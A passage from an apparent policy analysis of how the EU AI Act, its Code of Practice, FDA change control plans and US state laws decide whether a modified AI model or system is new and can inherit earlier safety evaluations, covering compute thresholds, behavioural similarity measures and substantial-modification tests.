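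Companies may get answers to such questions in private. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has relied mainly on technical talks with companies and expects to use its formal powers when talks are not enough.

A provider might fine-tune one version of a model for biology and another for working independently with software tools, then average their weights. Both versions come from one pre-training run, so the merged model counts as the same model under the EU rule. Averaging takes almost no compute, so the change would fall below a compute threshold, but the lifecycle rule at least keeps the merged model within the provider's continuing duties.

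The inherited results are weak evidence, though. The biology version may have passed because it couldn't carry out long tasks, and the other because it knew too little biology. The merged model could have both abilities, and neither set of tests measured them together. If the two versions came from different pre-training runs, the rule would not give a clear answer, because the merged model would descend from both.

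If a provider repeats its pre-training with the same data, design and methods, changing only the random starting weights, the result is a distinct model that needs its own documentation and risk assessment. The clause about "the model's previous" assessments doesn't cover it, since a new model has no previous assessments. To draw on the earlier model's assessments, the provider would have to rely on the looser recital or on the exemption for similarly safe or safer models.

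Yet the new model may resemble the original more closely than the reasoning version does, because the provider changed nothing on purpose in the fresh run but trained the reasoning version specifically to do more. How closely the models from two such runs match in dangerous abilities has to be tested, but the rule presumes more strongly that the original and its reasoning version are alike, even though they have more reason to differ.

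### Ancestry or behaviour

Using lineage as the reference class avoids circularity, and the AI Office can check lineage against training records. Versions from the same pre-training run also start with much of the same general knowledge, which gives some reason to expect similar results on knowledge tests. There is less reason to expect similar refusals or similar skill with tools, because providers train those mostly after pre-training. How close a lineage comes to being homogeneous, in Salmon's sense, might therefore depend on the property being tested.

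Pacchiardi and colleagues looked at grouping models by behaviour instead. In their first method, an assessor scores both models on several broad abilities and adds up the differences:

distance = |change in ability 1| + |change in ability 2| + … + |change in ability n|.

If the distance exceeds some limit, the altered model counts as new. They preferred this sum to the largest single difference because changes in the same direction accumulate. Suppose the limit is 2 and each of three updates raises a different ability by one level. Each release is 1 away from the one before it, but the third is 3 away from the original, so it counts as new. It would not count as new under the largest single difference, which is still 1.

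Their second method compares individual answers to multiple-choice questions. Two strong models will often agree simply because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement that one would expect from independent models of the same accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

If the observed agreement is 0.8 and the expected agreement is 0.6, the similarity is 0.5. Identical, fully confident answers score 1, and independent models score 0.

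They favoured the first method for deciding whether a general-purpose model is new, because it detects broad changes in ability. This makes it less suitable for deciding whether a safety result carries over. If a model improved only at designing viruses, its score for broad abilities might hardly change. The score would change a lot if the model became worse at everything, even though it would be no more capable of harm. An assessor would do better to compare the models on the particular risk, which the second method allows if its questions come from that field.

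They did not propose numerical limits, which they regarded as a policy choice that would benefit from experimental data. Grouping by behaviour, unlike grouping by lineage, also requires an assessor to test the new model to learn how its behaviour has changed, but the point of inheriting an evaluation is to avoid testing. Grouping by behaviour therefore saves work only if tests that take little effort can reliably predict the results of more demanding ones.

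## The EU rule for outside modifiers: one third of the training compute

Many people who change a model didn't build it. A hospital group might fine-tune a model whose weights anyone can download, and a security firm might train one to find flaws in software. Anyone who changes a model is a *downstream modifier* if they are separate from the original provider and don't work on its behalf. The lifecycle rule doesn't cover downstream modifiers, so they can create a new model without new pre-training and take on a provider's duties for it.

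The AI Act doesn't specify when this happens. The European Commission filled the gap in Section 3.2 of the Guidelines. It treats a modifier as a provider only if the modification causes a "significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". The usual sign of such a change is that

compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original model.

The legal test is whether the change is significant, and compute is only an indicator of that. In principle, the European Commission could treat a modifier who used very little compute as a provider if the change greatly increased the systemic risk. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, however, modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute. Most modifiers will probably rely on the one-third threshold.

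### When the original compute is unknown

Developers often keep their training compute secret. If a modifier can't be expected to know the original model's figure and can't estimate it, the European Commission uses a legal threshold instead. The cutoff is then a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it doesn't.

| Original model | Its training compute (FLOP) | Line if known | Line if unknown |
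|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk | 3 × 10^26 | 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| No systemic risk | 9 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| Systemic risk, because the Commission designated it | 3 × 10^24 | 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 |

For the first model, the threshold is thirty times higher if the modifier knows the original training compute. A modifier that spends 2 × 10^25 FLOP is far below the threshold if it knows that figure and six times over if it doesn't, even though the modified model is the same. One can defend the lower threshold as a precaution, since a modifier that doesn't know the original compute can't show that its own addition is relatively small. The lower threshold also gives modifiers of very large models a good reason to find out the original figure.

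For the third model, the modifier has the opposite incentive, because not knowing the figure raises the threshold. The higher threshold applies only if the modifier also can't estimate the figure, which limits this problem. The Guidelines include two ways to estimate it, one from the number of weights and the amount of training data, and one from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30% of the estimate, so acceptable estimates for the first model could put the threshold anywhere from about 8 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP.

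Even the exact figure of 10^26 is ten times the training compute at which the Act presumes that a model trained from scratch has systemic risk.

### What the ratio measures

The usual estimate of training compute shows what the rule compares. Let N be the number of weights, D the amount of text in the original training, and d the amount of text the modifier adds. If the modifier retrains all the weights, then

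original compute ≈ 6 × N × D

modification compute ≈ 6 × N × d

modification compute / original compute ≈ d / D.

The number of weights cancels out, so a modifier crosses the threshold by training the model on more than a third as much text as the original provider did. For a model originally trained on 15 trillion units of text, the threshold is 5 trillion.

The European Commission chose a ratio to treat large and small models equally. Its April 2025 draft had used a fixed threshold of about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. Training on 50 billion tokens takes 3 × 10^20 FLOP for a model with 1 billion parameters and 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP for one with 400 billion. Under the draft, only the modifier of the larger model would have crossed the threshold, even though both modifiers used the same amount of data.

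The ratio of new text to original text is still a crude guide to risk, because it doesn't account for what the text is about. In the example above, a billion units of virology text would be less than 0.01% of the original training, while slightly more than five trillion units of cookery text would exceed the one-third threshold. The threshold also doubles if the original provider trained on twice as much text, whether or not that makes the model harder to change.

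The derivation no longer holds when a modifier trains a model on model-generated text. For models with systemic risk, the compute used to generate non-public text also counts, including text the developer discards. The Commission gives the example of a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. Suppose the samples are equally long and come from a model the same size as the one being trained. At the usual 2 operations per parameter per token for generating and 6 for training, generation takes 200 units of compute and training takes 60, for a total of 260. For a model without systemic risk, the developer counts only the 60 units used for training.

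### The duties of a new provider

Under recital 109 of the Act, the duties that follow a modification cover only the modification itself. A provider might, for example, add information about the change and the new training data to the existing technical documentation.

The recital doesn't make clear whose duties it limits. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg reject the view that it concerns only original providers. An original provider often won't know about the change, and the recital refers to duties along the value chain, which would make little sense if only one company had any. They also describe an organisation that fine-tunes a powerful model on hate speech. If only the original provider could have duties, nobody would have to assess the result.

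The European Commission also considers that outsiders who modify a model can become providers. If the original model has no systemic risk, the new provider documents only its modification and limits its copyright policy and public summary of training content to the data it used. A modifier from outside the EU must also appoint a representative within it.

This limit lets the new model inherit most of the original's evaluations. The authorities see the original provider's results and a supplement about the change, and have to assume that the old results still hold for everything the supplement leaves out. That assumption is reasonable if training changes only what the modifier wanted to change, but training a model on legal texts might weaken its refusals while leaving its knowledge of chemistry intact.

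If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and take on the full duties of Article 55. The Guidelines apply the limit in recital 109 only to the documentation and copyright duties. The modifier can contest the presumption by showing that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones, perhaps because the modification removed abilities. It can't rely on added safeguards, because the Commission regards them as a way to reduce systemic risk, not proof that there is none.

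These duties could be hard for an outside modifier to carry out. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) points out that modifiers may know too little about the underlying model to find the risks they have created.

### The Commission's argument

The case for the threshold has four steps:

1. A modification that uses more than a third of the original compute will change the model significantly.
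2. The original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk, so its own assessment doesn't cover the result.
3. Smaller modifications change the model less, and the original provider can allow for them.
4. So only modifiers above the line need a provider's duties.

The European Commission states the first two steps but leaves the third implicit, although the exemption depends on it. The third step doesn't follow from the first two, because even if modifications that use a lot of compute almost always change a model's risks, those that use less may change them too.

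In effect, the rule puts every model that outsiders modify using less than a third of the original training compute into one reference class, and treats the models in it as alike for all risks. The class includes both medical chatbots and versions trained to write malware. The Guidelines base the threshold on an "expectation" and cite no measurements of how much models below it vary.

Hacker and Holweg object that even minimal fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour significantly and unexpectedly, and they cite experiments in which it did. They also point out that some changes use no training compute, such as connecting a model to a collection of documents or giving it new standing instructions.

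The claim about foresight is only partly right. An original provider can try the obvious modifications before release, for example by fine-tuning its own model to stop refusing and testing it for dangerous abilities. But, as Williams and colleagues argue, it is unlikely to predict every modification. Pacchiardi and colleagues knew of no technique that could limit in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning would change a model's behaviour, and doubted that one would appear soon. An original provider therefore has some basis for covering the modifications it has tried, but not every modification below the one-third threshold.

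The best argument for the rule is its simplicity. The many modifiers range from individuals to large corporations. They know roughly how much compute they have used, but most lack the skills to test for systemic risk. Hacker and Holweg agree that a compute threshold is clear, predictable and easy to enforce. Other laws still apply below the threshold. Hacker and Holweg argue that someone who substantially modifies a model could be liable as its manufacturer under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive. Liability gives modifiers a reason to be careful, though it mostly takes effect after someone has been harmed.

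The European Commission also admits that few modifications currently meet the criterion, so for now the rule exempts most modifiers. It calls the rule "primarily forward-looking", because modifiers may use more compute in future. The broad exemption seems intentional, since the Commission presents the high threshold as a way to let the vast majority of developers build on existing models without much regulatory burden.

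### Changes that add up, and changes through an API

Suppose a company fine-tunes the same model every month and uses 5% of the original training compute each time. It would cross the one-third threshold in the seventh month if the amounts are added together, but never if each is counted separately. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, says the Guidelines don't settle which method applies and advises modifiers to keep a running total.

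Different companies can also modify a model one after another. Suppose three do so, each adding 30% of the total compute used to train the version it received. Training compute rises to 1.3, then 1.69, then about 2.2 times the original amount. If each company may treat the version it received as the original model, none has exceeded the one-third threshold.

The rule also leaves a gap for models just below the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If an outsider adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP to a model trained with 9 × 10^24, the addition is below the one-third threshold of 3 × 10^24, but the total is now 1.1 × 10^25. If the original provider had done the same training, it would have had to notify the Commission. According to Hacker and Holweg, the April draft would have counted the outsider as a provider once the combined compute first crossed 10^25 FLOP. Section 3.2 of the final Guidelines has no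 such condition, so the Commission would have to designate the model or find a significant change in systemic risk.

Many customers fine-tune a model through an *API*, a connection for sending data to the provider's servers. The customer chooses the data, but the provider runs the training and keeps the weights. The European Commission decides case by case who has modified the model, and says that control of the weights may be an important factor. That suggests the original provider will often count as the modifier. The fine-tuned model is then another version of the provider's own model, covered by its continuing duties. If the customer counts as the modifier, its fine-tuning will almost always fall below the one-third compute threshold, so it won't take on a provider's duties.

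Giving this responsibility to the original provider makes sense because it can inspect the data, test the result and refuse the job. But a large provider may have thousands of customers who fine-tune its models, and it can't fully assess every version. It would need to group the versions, which raises the reference class problem again within a single company.

When someone downloads the weights and makes a small change, it is less clear who is responsible. Orrick reads the Commission's silence as leaving the original provider responsible for the modified model, even though modifiers have no duty to tell that provider what they changed. The firm suggests that providers use contracts to require reports, allow audits and restrict some kinds of fine-tuning. Such terms are harder to impose on people who download an open-source model. The model's provider could also lose the Act's exemptions for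 open-source models by imposing them, though the Commission accepts proportionate restrictions for safety.

### The same change made by two different actors

The rule treats outsiders very differently from the original provider. Suppose a provider that has signed the Code trained a model with systemic risk on 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Either the provider or an outsider then makes one of these changes and releases the result:

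| Change | If the original provider makes it | If an outsider makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning that removes most refusals (3 × 10^22 FLOP) | Full assessment before release | Below the line |
| Training on cyberattack tasks (3 × 10^25 FLOP) | Full assessment before release | Below the line if it knows the original compute, above it if not |
| Long further training that improves many abilities (1.5 × 10^26 FLOP) | Full assessment before release | Provider of a new model with systemic risk |

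Under Measure 7.6 of the Code, the original provider must do a full assessment in every row, because each change is deliberate and material. The outsider has the same duty only if it uses enough compute, unless the Commission relies directly on the significant-change test.

The difference has a practical reason, which is that the original provider already has the staff, test equipment and training records, so another assessment costs it much less than it would cost a newcomer. That matters for deciding who should pay for tests, but it doesn't make the old results more reliable. In each row the two modified models could be identical, and the original evaluation would then be equally good evidence about both.

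### Proposals for regulating modifiers

Williams and colleagues compared three policies. Governments could regulate modifiers directly, for example by requiring them to test for new dangerous abilities and report incidents. They could instead require the original developers to limit risky modifications. Those developers might become too restrictive, however, and the regulator might be unable to step in if their measures failed. Or governments could issue voluntary guidance and clarify how liability law applies. Williams and colleagues favour guidance and duties on the original developers, with targeted rules for modifiers who could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

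The EU regulates some modifiers directly, but it selects them by compute instead of by how likely they are to increase risk. Williams and colleagues say modifiers can increase risk either by improving a model's abilities or by weakening its safeguards. Compute is probably a better guide to improved abilities than to weakened safeguards. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that it is much harder to add skills or knowledge to a model than to remove them, so a proxy should account for the direction of the change, which a single threshold for all modifications doesn't do.

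Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third threshold and add *consequence scanning*, a structured check of what could go wrong, adapted from engineering failure analysis. A modifier would become a provider if it crossed the threshold or if the check revealed major risks. A company that connects a model to its ordinary archive would normally remain exempt, but one that connects a model to the files of a nuclear oversight agency might not, even though neither uses any training compute.

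An invented example shows why such a check could be useful. Suppose 10,000 people modify a model, all below the threshold, and 10 of the results are dangerous. As in the earlier example, missing a dangerous model is 50 times as bad as running a retest. Testing nobody would miss all 10 dangerous models, which is as bad as running 500 retests. That is still better than running 10,000 retests, so the Commission is right not to test everybody.

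Now suppose that 100 of these people used data on biology or cyberattacks, and that 8 of the dangerous models are theirs. Testing only those 100 takes 100 retests and misses two dangerous models, which is as bad as another 100 retests. The total of 200 is well below the 500 for testing nobody. If missing a dangerous model is more than 1,000 times as bad as a retest, testing everybody is better than testing nobody, but testing only the 100 is better than either until a miss is about 5,000 times as bad.

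The modifier carries out the check itself and has an interest in finding no major risk, because it then avoids a provider's duties. A check of the data and the purpose is also unlikely to reveal unexpected changes, which Hacker and Holweg emphasise when they criticise compute thresholds. They recommend that the original developer test the base model in general conditions and that the modifier test its own version in the setting where people will use it. If the developer keeps a copy of the base model, investigators can later check whether a fault was already there. Such testing would catch more than a check on paper, but it would also bring back much of the burden that the Commission wanted to avoid.

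### Measuring the change in behaviour

Pacchiardi and colleagues, in work for the Joint Research Centre, proposed comparing models' behaviour directly instead of counting compute. One of their two measures covers ability in four broad cognitive areas, and the other covers answers to individual questions. They thought it shouldn't matter whether a developer changed the model deliberately or the model changed by learning during use.

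The two measures can disagree. Suppose the original and the modified model each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly, but often succeed on different questions, and give the same answer 70% of the time. Two independent models of that accuracy would agree on about

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × ⅓ ≈ 65%

of the questions, where the last term covers cases in which both happen to choose the same wrong answer. The similarity score is then (0.70 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.13, close to the score of 0 for independent models. Yet the modified model may have exactly the same level of ability as the original.

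Pacchiardi and colleagues also describe the opposite case, in which a modified model gives the same answers as the original up to a certain difficulty but does much better at the next level. Most answers would be unchanged, but the ability score would rise. This case is more worrying for dangerous abilities, because new success on the hardest tasks may take a model past an alarm threshold.

Neither measure is designed to detect a loss of safeguards. A model that has stopped refusing harmful requests may keep the same abilities and the same answers to multiple-choice questions. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a model's propensities, and so its risk, can change while its abilities stay the same. They suggest adding a profile of propensities but leave the details to future work. The second measure also works best when the assessor can see the probability the model assigns to each option.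 An assessor who sees only the chosen answers can still calculate a score, but it is a weaker guide to how the models behave in use.

Their other approach is to predict the change in behaviour from facts about the modification, such as its cost and compute, the amount and variety of data, or how strongly the developer applied a technique. They mark compute as inapplicable to quantisation, for which the natural measure is how far the developer reduced the precision of the weights. Even for fine-tuning, the link between compute and behaviour depends on the method. Some methods train only a small set of added weights and cost much less than retraining the whole model.

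To find out which proxies work, they propose this procedure for each method of modification:

1. Choose the quantities that describe the modification.
2. Apply the method to several models while varying those quantities systematically.
3. Measure how much each model's abilities change.
4. If the quantities predict the change well enough, set a threshold for them.

For quantisation, Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest taking GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B and storing each model's weights at 8, 6 and 4 bits. They report no results from this experiment. The models are also tiny and old by current standards, so applying the findings to the most capable models would require another inference from one class of models to another. New methods of modification would need new experiments. They think regulators could start with the few methods that most people use.

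Direct measurement means testing the modified model to learn whether it needs testing, so it is useful only as a low-effort screen. Pacchiardi and colleagues expect it to be moderately burdensome, which may be acceptable for a large company but not for a hobbyist.

Proxies avoid the circularity because others have already tested models modified in the same way, so the modifier only has to look up where its own change falls. The reference class would be models changed by the same method and to a similar degree. That class is much narrower than everything below a third of the original compute, and researchers would have measured how much its members vary. The Commission's threshold is also a proxy, but the Guidelines give no experimental results showing how well it predicts changes in behaviour.

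## Substantial modification: whether the change was foreseen

The lifecycle rule and the one-third compute threshold apply to general-purpose models. The AI Act has a separate test for *high-risk systems*, products that use AI for a sensitive purpose such as hiring, education or policing. A company that sells a hiring tool built on someone else's language model must apply this test to the tool, even if nobody counts as having made a new model.

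Before selling a high-risk system, its provider carries out a *conformity assessment* to show that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, human oversight and accuracy. A *substantial modification* turns it, in law, into a new system that needs a new assessment. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, quotes the definition in Article 3(23), under which a change is substantial if

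- the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment, and
- it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

Read literally, the definition of substantial modification covers a change of purpose only if the change was also unforeseen. This condition makes little difference, because a purpose the provider had already assessed would not be new.

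The explanatory text in the European Commission's *Recital 128* is slightly broader, since it covers any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new software architecture. It also explains an exception, set out in Article 43(4), for systems that keep learning after release. Changes to these systems are not substantial if the provider specified them beforehand and assessed them during the conformity assessment.

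None of this applies yet, because the high-risk duties due to begin on 2 August 2026 were postponed. Technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, as the recitals of the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explain. The regulation postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products under EU safety law, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

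### A class described in advance

The substantial modification test groups later versions of a system by a description that the provider writes in advance. Every later version that fits the description shares the first assessment. Ferrario and a co-author call the set of permitted changes an "envelope", which is in effect a reference class.

Fixing the class in advance stops the provider from choosing the most flattering comparison after seeing a new version's results. When Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash, by contrast, it had several earlier models to choose from.

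The main weakness is that the provider decides how wide the envelope is. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes this as a strategic choice, because a broader initial assessment leaves fewer later changes to reassess. A provider might write that it will retrain its system every year on the same kind of data and keep its error rates within stated limits, or only that it will update the system from time to time to improve performance. The vaguer description would cover almost any change, so the versions within it could differ greatly. The class would then be far from homogeneous, in Salmon's terms, and the initial assessment would be poor evidence about most of the versions in it.

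Providers also have a financial reason to want a wide range of changes to count as foreseen. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that bringing some systems into compliance with the Act could cost up to €400,000.

It isn't clear how much detail a provider must give for a change to count as foreseen. For systems that keep learning, the provider must have specified and assessed the changes. The general definition requires only that the provider foresaw or planned the change, and a provider might argue that one sentence in a document is enough. CERRE takes a stricter view of learning systems, saying that their changes must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment. In June 2026 the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

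Ferrario considers it "practically untenable" for a provider to anticipate and analyse every permissible change, especially for systems built on generative AI.

Some old results remain valid when a new conformity assessment is required. The substantial modification test comes from EU product safety law, and the Commission's *Blue Guide* to that law says manufacturers need not repeat tests on aspects of a product that a modification didn't affect.

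### What foresight shows about safety

A provider that foresaw a change had the chance to assess it, but this is evidence of safety only if the provider used that chance well. An unforeseen security patch may be harmless, while a provider may go ahead with retraining even though it foresees that this could make its product less fair. The Act excludes harmless unforeseen changes by counting a change as substantial only if it also affects compliance or purpose. Planned changes that go wrong are harder to catch, particularly if the provider never set limits on their results.

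Planned changes can go wrong even when the plan covers every detail. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) trained nine language models to detect false answers to questions, using training sets of four sizes. They ran each of the 36 set-ups 59 times, for 2,124 runs in total, and varied only the random seed, which determines things like which examples the model sees and in what order. They counted a run as a failure if its accuracy, averaged over true and false answers, was below 70%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

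One set-up averaged 88%, but 12 of its 59 runs failed, several scoring close to chance. Most of the other runs scored about 97%. A provider that planned this retraining precisely and tried it once would probably have seen a score near 97% and concluded that the plan was safe, even though about one in five retrained versions would fail.

Averages were also misleading across the whole experiment. Of the 27 set-ups with an average above 70%, 15 failed in more than 10% of their runs.

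New data made a larger difference. One small model, BERT-base, passed all 59 times when trained on questions and answers, but failed 20 out of 29 times when Choi and colleagues adapted the same procedure to dialogue. This is an extreme case, since a company's new data will usually resemble its old data more closely than dialogue resembles question answering. Most of the models were also small and several years old, but the training procedure mattered for a larger one too. Mistral-7B failed in 21% of runs with one procedure and 2% with another, so an envelope that allowed both procedures would mix two different failure rates.

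A provider can check a planned change by carrying it out many times before release. If a procedure fails in a share ε of runs, the chance that N independent runs all pass is

(1 − ε)^N.

With ε = 10%, this chance falls below 10% at N = 22. So after 22 passes in a row, a provider can be 90% confident that the procedure fails at most one time in ten. To be 99% confident that it fails at most one time in a hundred, the provider needs 459 passes in a row.

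This is practical for many high-risk systems. Choi and colleagues trained and tested a model with 14 billion weights 59 times in about 2.6 hours. It is not feasible for pre-training the largest models, and in any case the result would apply only to the data the provider had used.

### Change control plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more demanding version of the same idea. A manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* along with a medical device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make the planned changes without a new application. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) describes two parts of the FDA's framework, a specification of the changes the manufacturer expects and a protocol for making them while keeping the device safe and effective.

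The manufacturer sets the protocol's acceptance criteria before the new version exists. According to Choi and colleagues, FDA guidance recommends that manufacturers record any version that fails the criteria and not release it.

Under such a plan, a retrained device inherits the FDA's permission for the change but not the earlier device's test results, at least for the properties in the criteria. The manufacturer has to test each version, so it matters much less whether the versions resemble each other. Suppose 20% of retrained versions are faulty, as in the worrying set-up above, and the acceptance test catches 95% of the faulty ones and never rejects a good one. For every 100 versions, the manufacturer releases 80 good ones and 1 faulty one, so about 1.2% of released versions are faulty, compared with 20% without the test.

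Under the AI Act, a provider must describe its planned changes in the technical documentation, including how it will keep the system compliant, and monitor the system after release. But the Act doesn't explicitly require a test protocol with pass marks for each new version. The FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan for changes before the manufacturer can use it, while providers of many stand-alone systems in the EU can carry out the conformity assessment themselves.

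Acceptance criteria do not protect against faults that nobody thought to test for. If they compare each version only with the previous one, small losses can also add up, just as small updates to a general-purpose model can. A fixed minimum would prevent this. CERRE suggests that the AI Office consider a similar safeguard, a periodic check of whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification, but warns that this would add to providers' costs.

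### One hiring tool, three updates

CERRE gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The example, with some invented details added, shows how the EU test works in practice.

Suppose the vendor plans to retrain the tool every year on the latest twelve months of applications. In the first assessment, the vendor commits that the tool will agree with expert recruiters about at least 85% of applicants, and that its error rates for men and women will differ by no more than 4 percentage points. The original version agrees with the recruiters about 88% of applicants, and its error rates differ by 2 points.

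After the first retraining the figures are 90% and 3 points, so the tool needs no new assessment. After the second they are 91% and 6 points. The vendor planned the retraining but not this result, so it can't rely on the plan, even though the tool has become more accurate.

If the vendor had written only that it would retrain regularly, it would have a better legal argument that it foresaw the change, but the old fairness results would be just as out of date.

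Suppose the vendor next replaces the language model inside the tool with a newer one from the same supplier, and the tool's accuracy changes a good deal. If the first assessment didn't cover such a swap, this is probably a substantial modification. The vendor could have tried to cover it by stating in advance that it would adopt its supplier's new models as they came out. It would then have foreseen the swap, but it couldn't have tested a model that didn't exist yet. Such a plan is of little use unless it specifies tests that any replacement must pass.

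The rule for general-purpose models may classify the same change differently. If both language models come from one pre-training run, the supplier has only updated its existing model, but the vendor may have a new system. Either way, the vendor can probably keep its earlier work on how recruiters check and override the rankings, but it should repeat the tests of accuracy, fairness and resistance to manipulated CVs.

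**A new use.** Finally, the retailer starts using the tool to decide which employees to promote, and feeds it performance reviews and attendance records. The weights haven't changed, but promotion is a separate use on the Act's list of high-risk purposes, so CERRE considers such a change likely to be a substantial modification if the first assessment didn't anticipate it.

The retailer made the change, so it becomes the provider of the modified system under the European Commission's *Article 25*. The vendor must help by supplying technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing, a list added by the 2026 amendment. This help matters for inheritance because the retailer can't judge which old results still hold unless it knows how the vendor got them. Tests of how accurately the tool reads a CV may still be useful, but they don't show whether it penalises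 employees for absences during parental leave.

Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might use the tool for all its vacancies instead of only entry-level ones, or lower the score applicants need to reach the shortlist. CERRE lists both as unresolved, although either could change who gets a job.

A planned change to one system can also undermine the assessment of another. In CERRE's hospital example, one system estimates each patient's risk from an operation, and a second uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm after surgery. The first system's provider retrains it as planned, and its estimates for elderly patients improve. The alarm system may then work less well because the risk scores it receives differ from those its own provider tested it with, even though neither system has undergone a substantial modification.

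The test is also hard to apply to general-purpose assistants, because they have no initial assessment to compare with. Personnel staff might gradually start using a chatbot to compare job candidates without anyone deciding to change its purpose. Yew and colleagues suggest that companies could exploit this kind of gap, for example by presenting a product for schools as a general-purpose model that happens to be useful in education.

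### When two versions are the same system

Ferrario argues that the Act contains an implicit theory of identity, in which a high-risk system remains the same system as long as it keeps its intended purpose and continues to meet the requirements in its first assessment. He would make this more precise by combining measures such as accuracy, safety and fairness into a few *trustworthiness levels*. A change within a level would not require a new assessment, but a drop to a lower level would. He prefers this to separate limits for each measure, which he thinks would set off too many unnecessary alarms.

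Combined levels are less suitable for deciding which results a new version can inherit. In the hiring example, the second retraining made the tool more accurate and less fair. If the two effects cancelled out, the combined level would stay the same even though one result was no longer valid. Separate limits may cause more false alarms, but they show which tests to repeat.

Ferrario also notes that the Act has no test for whether two stand-alone systems on sale at the same time count as the same system. A vendor might sell one hiring tool under two names with slightly different interfaces. If investigators found a fault in one, they would have to decide whether the finding applies to the other.

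EU law on medical devices does address this question. A manufacturer may use clinical data from another company's device if it shows that the two devices are technically, biologically and clinically similar and has enough access to the other device's data. This rule for inheriting evidence depends on demonstrated similarity, not on whether the change was foreseen. Ferrario objects that words such as "similar" make the rule imprecise, and that it compares whole devices instead of their AI components.

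Users may need to know about a change even when the system is legally the same. A doctor who has learned when to trust a diagnostic tool may rely on it wrongly after an update makes it give a different answer for the same patient. Ferrario and Hatherley propose that providers tell users about permitted changes once the changes pass a set threshold, since reporting every change would overwhelm users.

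### Similar words in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses a similar phrase but has no comparable test. It requires developers of *frontier models*, general models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law doesn't define the phrase, but developers with annual revenue above $500 million must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a model has changed enough to need a report.

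The developer therefore decides whether a modification is substantial. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a large developer doesn't follow its own framework, but a developer that sets a lax criterion can easily comply with that criterion. Smaller frontier developers must also publish reports, but they don't need a framework, so they don't have to explain how they decide.

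This works better when developers write specific criteria. A given rise in test scores, for example, would work much like an EU envelope, because the developer would have committed to it before building the next model. If the criterion is vague, the developer can wait until it has seen the results to decide whether the new model meets it.

A report under SB 53 also doesn't guarantee new tests. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, but the law doesn't prescribe which tests they run. A developer whose framework allows it could rely on an earlier model's results, as Google did for Gemini 3.6 Flash. Readers of the report might at least see that it had done so.

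Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. The amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires reports on substantially modified models. Developers will again be the first to judge what "substantially modified" covers, but the act creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which could press them to apply the phrase more consistently.

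## The EU exemption for models that are similarly safe or safer

California and New York let developers judge when a model has changed enough to need a new report. The EU's rule is more detailed. Under Appendix 2 of the Code of Practice, by Samwald and colleagues, a developer may treat a new model as a *similarly safe or safer model* if it compares well with a *safe reference model*, an earlier model whose risk counts as acceptable, even if the two share no weights. The developer can then skip some duties, most importantly evaluation by outside experts.

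The developer makes the comparison separately for each systemic risk. Every signatory must consider at least four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A model could qualify for the first but not for cyberattacks. Google split the risks similarly for Gemini 3.6 Flash, although it was applying its own safety policy.

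The Code compares single versions, so a less protected version presumably needs its own comparison, even if it has the same weights as a well-protected version already shown to be similarly safe.

### What makes a safe reference model

A reference model has to meet three conditions. The first is that it either has been through the Code's full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the AI Office, or was on the market before the Code's safety chapter came out on 10 July 2025.

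The second option requires no assessment under the Code, so until the August 2027 deadline for older models, a new model could depend on a reference model that nobody has assessed under these rules. The inheritance argument normally assumes that model A passed the test, but here it assumes only that model A was already on sale. A year or more of public use is decent evidence about common faults, but much weaker evidence about rare catastrophes such as a biological attack.

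The drafters probably included this option because there would otherwise have been no reference models when the Code appeared. The option becomes less useful as models improve, because few new flagship models will score as low as one from mid-2025. It will matter more for small, inexpensive models that are still above the compute threshold.

The second condition is that the developer knows enough about the reference model, including its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a developer's own models, but for another company's model only if the developer has everything it would need to do the full assessment itself, including the weights. A rival's closed model will rarely qualify, and a model with downloadable weights may not either if the other information is missing.

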